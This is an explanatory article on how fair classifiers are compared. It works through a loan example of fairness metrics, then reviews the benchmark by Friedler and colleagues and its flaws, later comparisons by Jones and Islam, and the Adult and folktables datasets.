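# Comparing Fair Classifiers: Benchmark Design and What Head-to-Head Evaluations Can Show

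## What a fair classifier is, and why two are hard to compare

Fair classification is a branch of machine learning that deals with automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. Most of the models are binary classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to sort new ones into two classes, such as "approve" and "reject". A classifier can be accurate overall and still approve one group far more often than another, or make most of its serious mistakes on one group. Researchers have responded with many fairness methods, which are procedures that reduce differences between groups in a classifier's decisions or errors. Hort, Chen and colleagues collected 341 publications on these methods for *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022). Fewer than ten appeared each year up to 2016, but 46 appeared in 2018.

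Many fair classifiers exist, and researchers have repeatedly compared them on the same data. Their rankings often disagree, partly because "better" has no single meaning for a fair classifier, as a small example shows.

### A loan example

Each person in a fairness dataset has features (such as income and credit history), a label and a sensitive attribute. The label is the recorded outcome that the classifier has to predict. It takes one of two values, and one of them counts as favourable, such as repaying a loan. The sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, defines the groups being compared. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the favourable label.

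In an invented example, a bank uses a model to decide on 1,000 loan applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. The favourable label applies to 175 people in group A and 75 in group B, giving base rates of 0.35 and 0.15. The model approves 150 people in A and 50 in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, favourable label (true positives) | 105 | 45 |
| Approved, unfavourable label (false positives) | 45 | 5 |
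| Rejected, favourable label (false negatives) | 70 | 30 |
| Rejected, unfavourable label (true negatives) | 280 | 420 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the label. Here 850 of the 1,000 decisions match (105 + 280 + 45 + 420), so accuracy is 0.85. The true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable label whom the model approves. It is 0.60 in both groups (105 of 175 in A and 45 of 75 in B). The false positive rate is the share of people with the unfavourable label whom the model approves. It is 0.138 in A (45 of 325) and 0.012 in B (5 of 425).

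### Four measures, four answers

The common fairness measures all compare such rates between groups.

| Measure | Definition | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap (also "statistical parity difference") | Difference between the groups' approval rates | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Disparate impact ratio | Disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's | 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 |
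| Equal opportunity gap | Difference between the groups' true positive rates | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 |
| Equalized odds gap | The larger of the differences in true positive rate and in false positive rate | about 0.13 |

Whether the model is fair depends on the measure. By equal opportunity it is perfectly fair, because someone who will repay has a 60% chance of a loan in either group. By demographic parity it is very unfair, because A's members get loans three times as often as B's. Equalized odds puts it somewhere in between, because the bank lends to A's future defaulters much more often than to B's. By accuracy within each group, which some papers use, the model does better for group B (0.93) than for group A (0.77).

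The disparate impact ratio comes from US employment law, where federal regulation treats a ratio below four-fifths as one possible piece of initial evidence of discrimination. Papers on fair classification often use 0.8 as a general pass mark, and the loan model's 0.33 would fall far short of it. But *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, warns that the rule has no validity outside employment law, and that even there a violation does not settle the case.

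Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was a bad target. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also penalizes a perfect model when the groups repay at different rates. A model that approved exactly the 250 people who repay would approve 175 in A and 75 in B, a gap of 0.20 in approval rates. The actual model has the same gap and makes 150 mistakes. Under equal opportunity and equalized odds, the perfect model would have no gap.

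Fairness criteria based on error rates, such as equalized odds, take the recorded labels as the truth, and this is the main point of disagreement over their use. If past injustice or bad measurement shaped the labels, matching them faithfully is a poor goal. Fairlearn suggests demographic parity for data with known biases, and equalized odds where the historical record is sound and both kinds of error matter about equally. A benchmark cannot check from the data alone whether either condition holds.

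Metrics with the same name can also have different formulas. Hort and colleagues define equalized odds as the sum of the two signed differences, while Fairlearn takes the larger of them. Both formulas give 0.13 for the loan model because one of its differences is zero. But if a model has a difference of +0.10 in one rate and −0.10 in the other, the sum is 0 and the larger difference is 0.10.

Nor can a better model satisfy every criterion at once. A score is calibrated within groups if, among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% have the favourable label in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a calibrated score can also have balanced errors, with the same average score across groups for people who share a label, only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. For yes-or-no decisions,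 Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the same conflict from an identity:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

Here p is the base rate and precision is the share of approved people who have the favourable label. The loan model has a precision of 0.70 in A and 0.90 in B. If the bank equalised precision at 0.70 and kept both true positive rates at 0.60, the false positive rate would have to be 0.138 in A and 0.045 in B. No algorithm could equalise the false positive rates without giving up equal precision or equal true positive rates.

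### Fairness methods and the trade-off with accuracy

An unconstrained model, such as the loan model, is trained only for predictive performance. Fairness methods can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data; one early technique, "massaging", flips the labels of cases near the decision boundary. In-processing changes the training procedure, often by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing changes the decisions of a finished model, most often with group-specific thresholds, which set a separate score cut-off for each group. In-processing is the most common. Of the publications that Hort and colleagues gathered, 212 use it, compared with 123 for pre-processing and 56 for post-processing, and some use more than one.

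As Caton and Haas (2020) explain in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, pre-processing and post-processing work with any training software, and post-processing needs only the predictions and the sensitive attribute, so it suits a model whose inner workings are inaccessible. Only in-processing can optimise for fairness during training, but the developer needs access to the training objective to use it.

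Now suppose the bank applies some fairness method, M, and gets a model with accuracy 0.83 and a demographic parity gap of 0.10. The gap has halved, but the bank makes 20 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so neither model dominates the other. A fairness score alone can't establish whether M is an improvement, since a bank that approved nobody would have a gap of zero on all three gap measures and an accuracy of 0.75.

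Most fairness methods have a trade-off parameter, such as the weight of the unfairness penalty, that sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. Varying it produces a series of results that form the method's trade-off curve. We can tell little about the rest of the curve from the single point (0.83, 0.10). If a milder setting of M gave accuracy 0.85 and a gap of 0.16, M would dominate the unconstrained model after all. If the bank could instead reach 0.84 and 0.10 by giving its original model group-specific thresholds, it would do better to drop M. This is plausible, since Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that such thresholds matched every other method they tried.

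It is therefore natural to compare Pareto frontiers. A Pareto frontier is the set of results that no other result beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, recommends reporting frontiers partly because this addresses the suspicion that someone picked a flattering point for each method. Comparing two methods at the same parameter value is not a substitute, since a penalty weight of 0.5 can mean different things in different algorithms. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) accordingly ranks settings by the fairness and predictive quality they achieve, not by the value of the penalty.

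The theoretical frontier covers every possible decision rule for a population, while the empirical frontier covers only the results an experiment produced. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, showed that the location of the theoretical frontier depends on the population, what the decision-maker gains or loses from each outcome, and the fairness measure, but not on the kind of fairness method. A benchmark observes only the empirical frontier, so it can show how far each method got with a certain dataset and a certain amount of tuning. Two methods' curves can also cross, with one ahead where the fairness gap must be tiny and the other ahead where a moderate gap is acceptable. Neither method is then better overall, and the choice depends on how much accuracy the user will give up.

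### What every comparison has to decide

Before a comparison yields a single number, someone has to make a series of choices, and a different choice can change the ranking.

- Which datasets, and how many. The publications in Hort and colleagues' survey used 2.7 on average, and 90% of them used four or fewer.
- Which groups. Most studies take one sensitive attribute at a time and split it in two. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that this can hide discrimination against people at an intersection, such as Black women, when neither Black people nor women as a whole show a gap.
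- Which measures. Hort and colleagues counted 109 in use, and 45% of the publications with experiments relied on just one.
- How much tuning each method gets. Besides its trade-off parameter, a method has ordinary training settings such as the learning rate. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, re-ran seven in-processing methods under many such settings and found that most could reach comparable results once they had been free to search. The unconstrained model needs the same care. On image data, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, found that many fairness methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned unconstrained model.
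- Which underlying model. The same fairness method can sit on top of a logistic regression, a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees, and a method may look good only because its authors gave it the stronger base. Some 70% of the surveyed publications tried one type of model only.
- How many runs. A split is one random division of a dataset into a training part and a test part, and the benchmark that Friedler and colleagues published in 2019 found fairness scores sensitive to which split the researchers happened to draw. The loan example shows how large the effect can be. With only 75 favourable labels in group B, chance in the draw of applicants gives the equal opportunity gap a standard deviation of about 0.07, even if the true gap is zero. Of the 324 surveyed publications with experiments, 143 state how many runs they made, most often ten or five.
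- Which labels to treat as the truth. A bank learns who repays only from the people it lent to, and a police force records arrests, which are a poor stand-in for crimes. Suppose that 25 of the rejected applicants in group B whose label is unfavourable would in fact have repaid. B's true positive rate is then 45 of 100, and the equal opportunity gap goes from 0 to 0.15 although the bank has not changed a single decision.

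## The 2019 comparative study by Friedler and colleagues

Researchers who proposed a fairness method used to make most of these choices themselves, often inside the method's own code. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, described two resulting problems. Researchers tended to bundle the code that prepared a dataset with the code that trained the fair classifier, which made it hard for others to run a rival method on the same input. They also tended to report only one or two measures, and a method reported only by its disparate impact ratio can't be compared with one reported only by its error rates. Friedler and colleagues thought the difficulty of comparing methods was the main reason so few organisations used fair classifiers.

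Friedler and colleagues built an open benchmark, with its own software, to compare several methods under the same conditions. Among earlier tools, FairTest and Themis check a single model for signs of discrimination, and Fairness Measures runs one chosen algorithm across many datasets.

### One pipeline for every method

The software reads the data, preprocesses them, trains and scores the methods, and analyses the results, saving files along the way so that others can check each step. Every method gets the same rows, preprocessing and splits, and is scored on every measure. Users can add new datasets, methods and measures. Two lines of code start the whole benchmark, according to *Fairness-aware machine learning*, the package's page on PyPI, the Python software index. The code was last changed in December 2022, according to *algofairness/fairness-comparison*, its entry in Ecosyste.ms, a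 directory of open-source projects.

The benchmark has five datasets.

| Dataset | People | Label to predict | Sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | Whether a firefighter qualified for promotion | Race |
| Adult | 32,561 | Income above or below $50,000 | Race, sex |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Sex, age |
| ProPublica recidivism | 6,167 | Rearrest within two years | Race, sex |
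| ProPublica violent recidivism | 4,010 | Rearrest for a violent crime within two years | Race, sex |

Ricci comes from a 2009 US Supreme Court case about a promotion exam, and Adult comes from the 1994 US census. The news organisation ProPublica collected the last two in Florida to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Later researchers documented faults in all but Ricci. Ricci is an odd test because its label depends only on whether the combined exam score reached 70, so a classifier that has the exam results can predict it almost perfectly.

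Because some methods accept only certain kinds of input, Friedler and colleagues made several versions of each dataset. The "original" version has had only basic cleaning. The "numerical" version uses one-hot encoding, which replaces each category with a set of yes-or-no columns. The "numerical+binary" version also reduces the sensitive attribute to two values, such as "White" and "not White". Where a dataset has two sensitive attributes, they added a combined one, with values like "White-Woman". They directly compare methods that accept the same version and treat comparisons across versions as less conclusive.

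They then split each dataset at random ten times, using two thirds for training and one third for testing. The Adult test set has about 10,000 people after cleaning, but the Ricci test set has 39, so changing one decision there moves accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

The study used four classifiers without fairness adjustments as baselines. Logistic regression adds up weighted features into a score. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that separates the two classes by the widest margin. A decision tree classifies each case through a series of yes-or-no tests. Gaussian naive Bayes treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the probabilities.

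### Four fairness methods and their settings

Friedler and colleagues chose fairness methods with public code and tried to cover different stages of intervention. They included one pre-processing method and three in-processing methods but no post-processing method, although Hardt and colleagues had published one two years before the study's preprint.

Calders and Verwer (2010) train two naive Bayes models, one per group, and classify each person with their group's model. Their procedure measures the difference in approval rates between the groups, adjusts the models' probabilities slightly to shrink it, retrains, and repeats. The benchmark searches one setting, a prior called β, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

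**Feldman and colleagues (2015)** change the features and leave the labels alone. Suppose the 80th percentile of income is 60,000 in group A and 40,000 in group B. Full repair moves both incomes to their median, 50,000, and does the same at every other percentile and for every other feature. Each person keeps their rank within their own group, but their income no longer indicates which group they belong to. Any classifier can be trained on the repaired data, so the benchmark includes a version of this method for each baseline classifier. A parameter λ sets how far each value moves. With λ = 0.5, the two incomes become 55,000 and 45,000. The default is full repair (λ = 1), and the grid runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

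Kamishima and colleagues (2012) add a penalty for unfairness to the loss that logistic regression minimises. The penalty's weight, η, defaults to 1, and the search covers values from 0 to 300, more densely at the low end.

**Zafar and colleagues (2017)** ran into a mathematical obstacle: a direct constraint on approval rates makes the training problem non-convex, and such problems are hard to solve. They constrain a substitute instead, the covariance between the sensitive attribute and each person's signed distance from the decision boundary:

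covariance = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) d(xᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on the person's group, s̄ is its average, and d(xᵢ) is positive for people whom the model approves. The constraint keeps the covariance below a limit c. A second version instead minimizes the covariance while keeping the loss within a factor 1 + γ of the best achievable. Friedler and colleagues searched ten logarithmic steps from 0.001 to 1, but did not say whether these were values of c or γ.

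They also write that c = 0 forces the outcome to be completely independent of the sensitive attribute, which is too strong. With two groups, the covariance equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the groups' average distances, where q is one group's share of the data, so a covariance of zero only makes the averages equal. For example, if half of group A sits at +3 and half at −1, while everyone in group B sits at +1, both averages are 1, but the model approves half of A and all of B. Some of the apparent failure to reach demographic parity may come from using covariance as a substitute for independence, not from the tuning.

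### Choosing parameters on the test split

For each method, Friedler and colleagues automatically searched for the parameter value with the best accuracy and the one with the best fairness score. They do not explain in the preprint which data they used to choose these values. This matters because a test split can estimate performance on new people only if it was not used to build the model.

Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, read the benchmark's code and found that the search scored every candidate value on the test split and returned the best one. If all 21 values of λ were equally good and their test errors were unrelated, the best would still look about 1.9 standard deviations better than it is. German Credit's test split has 333 people, which gives an accuracy of 0.75 a standard deviation of 0.024, so the inflation could reach about 4.5 percentage points. In practice,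 different settings of one method make many of the same mistakes, so the true figure must be lower. The inflation benefits only the fairness methods, because the baselines had no grid to search.

In fact the baselines had no tuning at all, and Feldman's method sits on top of them. Schelter and colleagues also found that:

- the software leaves numerical features on their original scales, which harms SVMs and regularised linear models in particular;
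- it deletes every row with a missing value, 2,399 of them in Adult, where country of origin is four times as likely to be missing for non-white people as for white people;
- it draws the splits without a fixed random seed, so nobody can redraw the same ten.

They could not reproduce the published results directly. These faults probably did not hide a method that clearly beat the others, but they make any small margin in the benchmark hard to trust, especially one between a fairness method and a baseline.

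### No winner, and a wide spread between splits

Friedler and colleagues plotted accuracy against the disparate impact ratio for each method on each dataset, with one dot per split. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on all five datasets, though a method could beat every rival on four datasets and still fail that test. Each method occupied a different region of the trade-off. With sex as the sensitive attribute on the Adult dataset, the Zafar method potentially offered the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its disparate impact ratio varied so much between splits that Friedler and colleagues hesitated to recommend it.

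*A comparative study* is still cited mostly for its finding that results varied across train-test splits. Friedler and colleagues concluded that fairness methods might be more brittle than people had thought. For example, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which tests one post-processing method on eight tasks, describes the benchmark by its sensitivity to splits.

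The study's design can't quite establish that fairness methods are brittle. A new split changes both the people the model is trained on and the people it is tested on, and only the first change bears on brittleness. Even a fixed model would get different scores on different test sets of 39 firefighters. To show brittleness, the study would have to show that fairness methods vary more than the four baselines do on the same splits, and the preprint's text contains no such comparison. Schelter and colleagues saw about as much variation in their own experiments with default settings, and they suggest that a lack of tuning often causes it.

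Encoding also mattered, mostly for the SVM. When an SVM was trained on data repaired with Feldman's method, accuracy was consistently higher with a two-valued race attribute than with the full list of races. With the other classifiers, encoding made little difference to accuracy, and the disparate impact ratio also depended less on it. Friedler and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The repair works group by group, and larger groups may preserve more of the useful information. One-hot encoding also adds columns, which can make it harder for an SVM to find a good boundary. Because the SVM ran on unscaled features, it is hard to say how much of the effect would remain if they were scaled.

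They also ran the methods on the Adult dataset with race, sex and the two combined. Sex strongly predicts income in that dataset, so the disparate impact ratio for sex stayed low even after the fairness methods were applied. The ratio was higher for race and in between for the combined attribute. The Zafar method's results varied far more on the combined attribute than on race or sex alone.

### Do the fairness measures agree with one another?

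By 2018 researchers had defined more than twenty fairness measures, and Friedler and colleagues wanted to know how many were redundant. They ran two combinations of dataset and method, each on ten splits with various parameter settings, and calculated how strongly each pair of measures correlated, using an estimator that gives outlying runs less weight.

The measures fell into two clusters. One contains the measures of approval rates, the disparate impact ratio and the "CV" score (1 minus the demographic parity gap). The other contains measures based on accuracy, true positive rate or true negative rate within each group, and overall accuracy correlated with this cluster. Unexpectedly, the share of rejected people in a group who in fact have the favourable label clustered with the approval rates. Friedler and colleagues inferred that it matters little which of the error-based measures a researcher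 uses, and that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy mainly concerns approval rates.

For the second cluster, the paper allows three ways to turn the groups' separate accuracies into one number: the ratio to the privileged group's value, the difference from it, or the plain average over groups. The ratio and the difference measure disparity, but the average measures performance. In the loan example, accuracy is 0.77 in group A and 0.93 in group B, so the average is 0.85. Overall accuracy is also 0.85, because the two numbers are always identical when the groups are the same size. Averaging true positive rates causes the same problem. A model with rates of 0.60 in both groups has the same average as one with rates of 0.90 and 0.30, although the first has no equal opportunity gap and the second has a gap of 0.60.

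The preprint does not state whether the correlation plots used the average, the ratio or the difference. If they used the average, accuracy correlates with the "fairness" measures by construction, and the correlation is not evidence about whether accurate models are also fair. If they used the ratio or the difference, the correlation is a real finding, but it comes from only two pairs of dataset and method.

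*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) provides later data for checking the claim that error-based measures are interchangeable. It reports scores on the Adult dataset for 22 models, a plain logistic regression and 21 fair variants. Two of the scores are true disparity measures, 1 minus the absolute gap in true positive rates and 1 minus the absolute gap in true negative rates. Across the 22 models, these two scores have a correlation of about −0.07. One variant scores 0.71 on the first and 0.97 on the second, and another scores 0.97 and 0.87. These results come from a single dataset and compare different methods, whereas Friedler and colleagues compared different runs of one method. But people use benchmarks to choose between methods, and for that purpose the choice of error-based measure clearly matters.

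The preprint also wrongly gives "positive predictive value" as another name for the true positive rate, and "negative predictive value" as another name for the true negative rate. Positive predictive value is precision, and in group B of the loan example, precision is 0.90 while the true positive rate is 0.60. The preprint's formula for the true positive rate is correct, so the error seems to be only in the name. It is still an unfortunate error here, because Chouldechova's identity is about the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates. Precision itself appears in the preprint's list of measures as "s-Calibration+".

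### Three recommendations and a revised abstract

Friedler and colleagues end with advice for anyone who publishes a new method:

- Report results for more than one plausible way of preprocessing the data, and use the same preprocessing for all the methods in a comparison.
- Introduce a new fairness measure only if it behaves differently from the existing ones. They consider error rates within each class, plus either the disparate impact ratio or the CV score, a good minimal set.
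- Report both performance and stability over a moderate number of random splits, since a single split is not enough.

The paper's advice on preprocessing and splits is still sound and doesn't depend on the benchmark's tuning. Its minimal set of measures also remains reasonable, because it covers both approval rates and errors. But the paper's reason for choosing that set is weaker than it looked, and a study that reports the gap in only one type of error could miss a large gap in the other.

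*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* was published in January 2019, over ten pages of the proceedings of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. It kept the preprint's title, but the abstract changed slightly. The preprint's abstract attributes brittleness to fluctuations in the dataset, which the benchmark simulates by varying the splits. The published abstract adds different forms of preprocessing as a second cause. It also drops the phrase "a large number of existing datasets", which was an overstatement because the study used five.

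### Two larger studies of the same kind

Two later groups kept the basic design of testing many methods on shared data and set out to add what they thought Friedler and colleagues had left out.

| | Friedler and colleagues | Jones and colleagues | Islam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness methods | 4 | 8 | 13, in 18 variants |
| Post-processing methods | None | None | 3 |
| Datasets | 5 real | 3 real, 4 synthetic | 3 real |
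| Repetitions | 10 splits | 3 to 5 splits | 5 folds, and 10 splits for stability |
| Also examined | Encoding of the input | Decision thresholds, calibration, training time | Running time, errors in the data, underlying model |

In *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020), Jones, Hickey and colleagues at Experian, a credit-data company, made two criticisms of the benchmark by Friedler and colleagues. It did not account for the decision threshold, and it compared methods at single points without following how the results change with the trade-off parameter. The second criticism is slightly harsh, because Friedler and colleagues did vary the parameter for two pairs of method and dataset, though they didn't use the resulting curves to compare methods.

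Jones and colleagues tested 28 pipelines, each a classifier with or without a fairness method. They tuned the ordinary training settings by cross-validation inside the training data, which avoids the worst fault of the earlier code. They then applied two threshold policies, one that approves everyone with a score above 0.5 and one that approves about 20% of people, as a lender with a fixed budget might. For each dataset and policy, they looked for the most accurate model with a disparate impact ratio above 0.8.

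Changing the policy changed the winner in seven of the eight tests (Adult counts twice, once for sex and once for race). On German Credit, for example, the winner went from boosted trees on reweighted data (accuracy 0.76) to a neural network with a fairness penalty (0.57). In two of the seven changes, the new winner was another version of the old method. The winners' scores come from whichever repetition had the highest test accuracy, so they are too high, and with three to five repetitions some of the switches could be luck. Even so, fixing the threshold at 0.5 can decide a benchmark's ranking.

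Plain classifiers nearly always failed to reach a disparate impact ratio of 0.8, although their true positive rates were often close to equal. Raising the ratio above 0.8 usually lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.04, but by 0.13 to 0.16 on the Titanic passenger list, where sex is a very strong predictor of survival. The plain classifiers always had the best-calibrated scores. Jones and colleagues also found no support for the common belief that simpler models are fairer.

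They wanted a single number for each method that would not depend on the threshold or on the trade-off parameter, and they proposed "fair efficiency". Take a measure m, scaled from 0 to 1 with 1 as the best value, and average it over all thresholds τ and all parameter values λ:

K = ∫∫ m(λ, τ) dτ dλ

The same calculation gives one result for predictive performance, Kₚ, and one for fairness, K_f. Fair efficiency is their harmonic mean, 2KₚK_f/(Kₚ + K_f), which is low if either one is low.

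λ has no natural scale, yet fair efficiency depends on the scale chosen. Suppose that a method's fairness score equals λ, so that its average over the range from 0 to 1 is 1/2. If we define a new λ as the square of the old one, the score equals the square root of the new λ, and its average is 2/3. The method can reach the same results and has the same trade-off curve, but its fair efficiency has changed. This problem also arises in practice. Two methods that rely on Lagrange multipliers did badly on fair efficiency, which Jones and colleagues attribute to a parameter that raised fairness over only a small part of its range. They acknowledge that the methods may not be ineffective. Averaging over the whole range also counts settings that no user would choose. Comparing the trade-off curves directly avoids both problems.

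Islam and colleagues are database researchers, and they asked how methods handle large or messy data. They ran their 18 variants and a plain logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They found no single best method either. Methods improved the measure they targeted, but their effect on other measures was unpredictable.

Friedler and colleagues did find that how much accuracy a fairness method loses depends heavily on how unfair the starting model is by the measure in question. On Adult, the plain model had an accuracy of 0.84. Its error rates were nearly equal between men and women, but its disparate impact ratio was only 0.27. Methods that aimed at demographic parity therefore had to change many decisions. Feldman's repair reached a ratio of 0.80 with an accuracy of 0.79, and a resampling method by Kamiran and Calders reached 0.79 with an accuracy of 0.77. The version of Zafar's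 method that aims at equalized odds had little to repair and kept an accuracy of 0.82. These accuracies are also less impressive given that predicting a low income for everybody on Adult would score about 0.76.

Islam and colleagues measured how much time each method added to the plain model, with up to 31,000 rows and between two and ten attributes. Post-processing was generally fastest and scaled best because it changes only the predictions. The slowest pre-processing methods were mostly those that model causal relationships among attributes, and the running time of several seemed to grow exponentially with the number of attributes. Feldman's repair and the resampling method were about as fast as post-processing. Jones and colleagues had found similar differences among in-processing methods. One that retrains boosted trees many times took over 50 seconds on average, and one based on Zafar's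 covariance sometimes got stuck for more than 100 seconds.

To test robustness, Islam and colleagues corrupted the COMPAS training data in three ways. One version swapped people's ages with their numbers of prior convictions, another rescaled the convictions and added noise to the ages, and the last deleted some values of race and of the label and filled them in with a standard method. Each version corrupted the records of 50% of African-Americans and 10% of everyone else, to imitate data that are worse for one group. Most pre-processing and in-processing methods lost 5 to 10% in accuracy. Methods that target error rates also lost 8 to 20% on their own fairness measure, while those that target approval rates usually stayed within 5%. The corrupted features had little effect on post-processing, but it lost 5 to 10% in fairness when race and labels were wrong, since it depends on both. These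 are worst cases, because Islam and colleagues show only the version of the data that hurt each method most.

They also paired the pre- and post-processing methods with five types of classifier on Adult. Pre-processing results varied a lot with the classifier, while post-processing results hardly changed. This supports Friedler and colleagues' decision to run Feldman's repair with every baseline.

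Islam and colleagues found post-processing 2 to 5% less accurate than other methods with the same fairness target, whereas Cruz and Hardt found a year later that group-specific thresholds matched every other method. The most likely explanation is that the two studies used different kinds of post-processing. Islam and colleagues describe a version of Hardt and colleagues' method that randomly changes some of the model's yes-or-no predictions. Because it has no access to the model's scores, it can't distinguish borderline applicants from those with very low scores, as a threshold does.

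Islam and colleagues also repeated the experiment behind Friedler and colleagues' best-known result. They ran every method on ten random splits of Adult, with two thirds of the data for training, and found that variation was generally low, with few outliers. Results on their other datasets were similar. Friedler and colleagues had used the same dataset and proportions for their stability plots, so data size can't explain the disagreement on Adult. Part of it may come from the scoring. Friedler and colleagues used the raw disparate impact ratio, which has no upper limit and jumps when the approval rate in the denominator is small. Islam and colleagues flipped any ratio above 1, so their score stays between 0 and 1. The two groups may also be describing similar variation in different words, since both present the spread mainly in plots and neither says how much variation would count as unstable.

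## Test data: Adult, COMPAS and their replacements

The comparisons by Friedler, Jones and Islam and their respective colleagues all used Adult and German Credit, and two of them also used COMPAS. These datasets are common in other fairness research too. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 fairness articles from conferences and workshops held between 2014 and mid-2021 and documented 226 datasets. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Only nine datasets appeared in ten or more articles, and over 100 appeared in just one.

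In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) counted 280 experiments on fair classification of tabular data in 142 papers, where an experiment means one dataset used in one paper. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit account for 179 of these experiments (64%), so any peculiarity of these three datasets affects a large part of the evidence about fairness methods.

### Adult and its 50,000-dollar cut-off

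*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced Adult to a 1994 supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households. Adult's documentation mentions only a "1994 Census database", so the researchers had to match its columns one by one against more than 400 candidate variables. Their reconstruction has 49,531 people, slightly more than the original, and includes each person's actual income.

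The median US income in 1994 was $26,000. An income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of the whole population, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women, so only about one in nine women had the favourable label, an income above $50,000. A logistic regression trained on Adult is right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, so judged by accuracy it seems to do best for the disadvantaged groups. Ding and colleagues call this pattern atypical. It mostly reflects how few people in these groups earned over $50,000, since a model that predicted a low income for every woman would be right about 89% of the time.

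With the real incomes, they could move the cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000 and train new models at each step. They started with gradient boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and applied three fairness methods. Learning fair representations (LFR), a pre-processing method, re-encodes people's features so that they reveal less about group membership. The reductions method, which is in-processing, repeatedly retrains the model on reweighted data to push it towards a fairness constraint. The third was the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues.

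The methods had to give up much more accuracy to reach demographic parity near an income cut-off of $25,000 than near $50,000. Fairness seems to require little loss of accuracy on Adult partly because the dataset's cut-off is $50,000. When the reductions method enforced demographic parity, the remaining equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At high cut-offs, so few people had the favourable label that uncertainty in the equal opportunity gap made it hard to compare methods at all.

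Ding and colleagues chose LFR's settings at the $50,000 cut-off and left the reductions method on its defaults, so some of the change may come from settings that suited one cut-off better than another. But the unconstrained model's gaps also changed a great deal, which can't be due to a fairness method's settings.

### The folktables tasks

Ding and colleagues built their replacement for Adult from the American Community Survey, a legally mandatory survey sent to about 3.5 million US households a year. They defined five prediction tasks and released them in the Python package folktables, which also lets users define new ones. The accuracies below are for the 2018 national data.

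| Task | Label to predict | People | Accuracy of one answer for everybody | Accuracy of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance, among people under 65 with low incomes | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year ago, among people aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
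| ACSEmployment | Being employed | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Each task has separate datasets for the fifty states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, or 255 datasets per task. ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 cut-off so that it can replace Adult, but by 2018 about 37% of the people in the sample earned more than that.

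Some tasks are more useful than others for comparing methods. On ACSMobility, boosted trees are only 2.1 percentage points more accurate than predicting the same outcome for everyone. Because that constant prediction leaves no gap between groups, achieving perfect parity lowers accuracy by at most about two points. A method that has destroyed nearly all the useful information can therefore still look like a good compromise between accuracy and fairness.

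Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on ACSIncome in each state and then applied the three methods to reduce the demographic parity gap between White and Black people. LFR reduced the gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Group-specific thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. A paper that tested group-specific thresholds in a single state could accurately report either figure, depending on the state.

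Models also transferred poorly between states. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in the other 49, accuracy and the fairness gap could each go up or down, and thresholds that gave parity in the training state did not reliably give it in others. Results changed less over time. A national model trained on 2014 data lost a little accuracy each year up to 2018, while its demographic parity gap stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness method.

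Anyone applying a fairness method must also decide whether to apply it once to the whole country or separately to each state. The table shows both options for ACSIncome.

| Model | National accuracy | National gap | State-by-state accuracy | State-by-state gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained boosted trees | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| With LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
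| With group-specific thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

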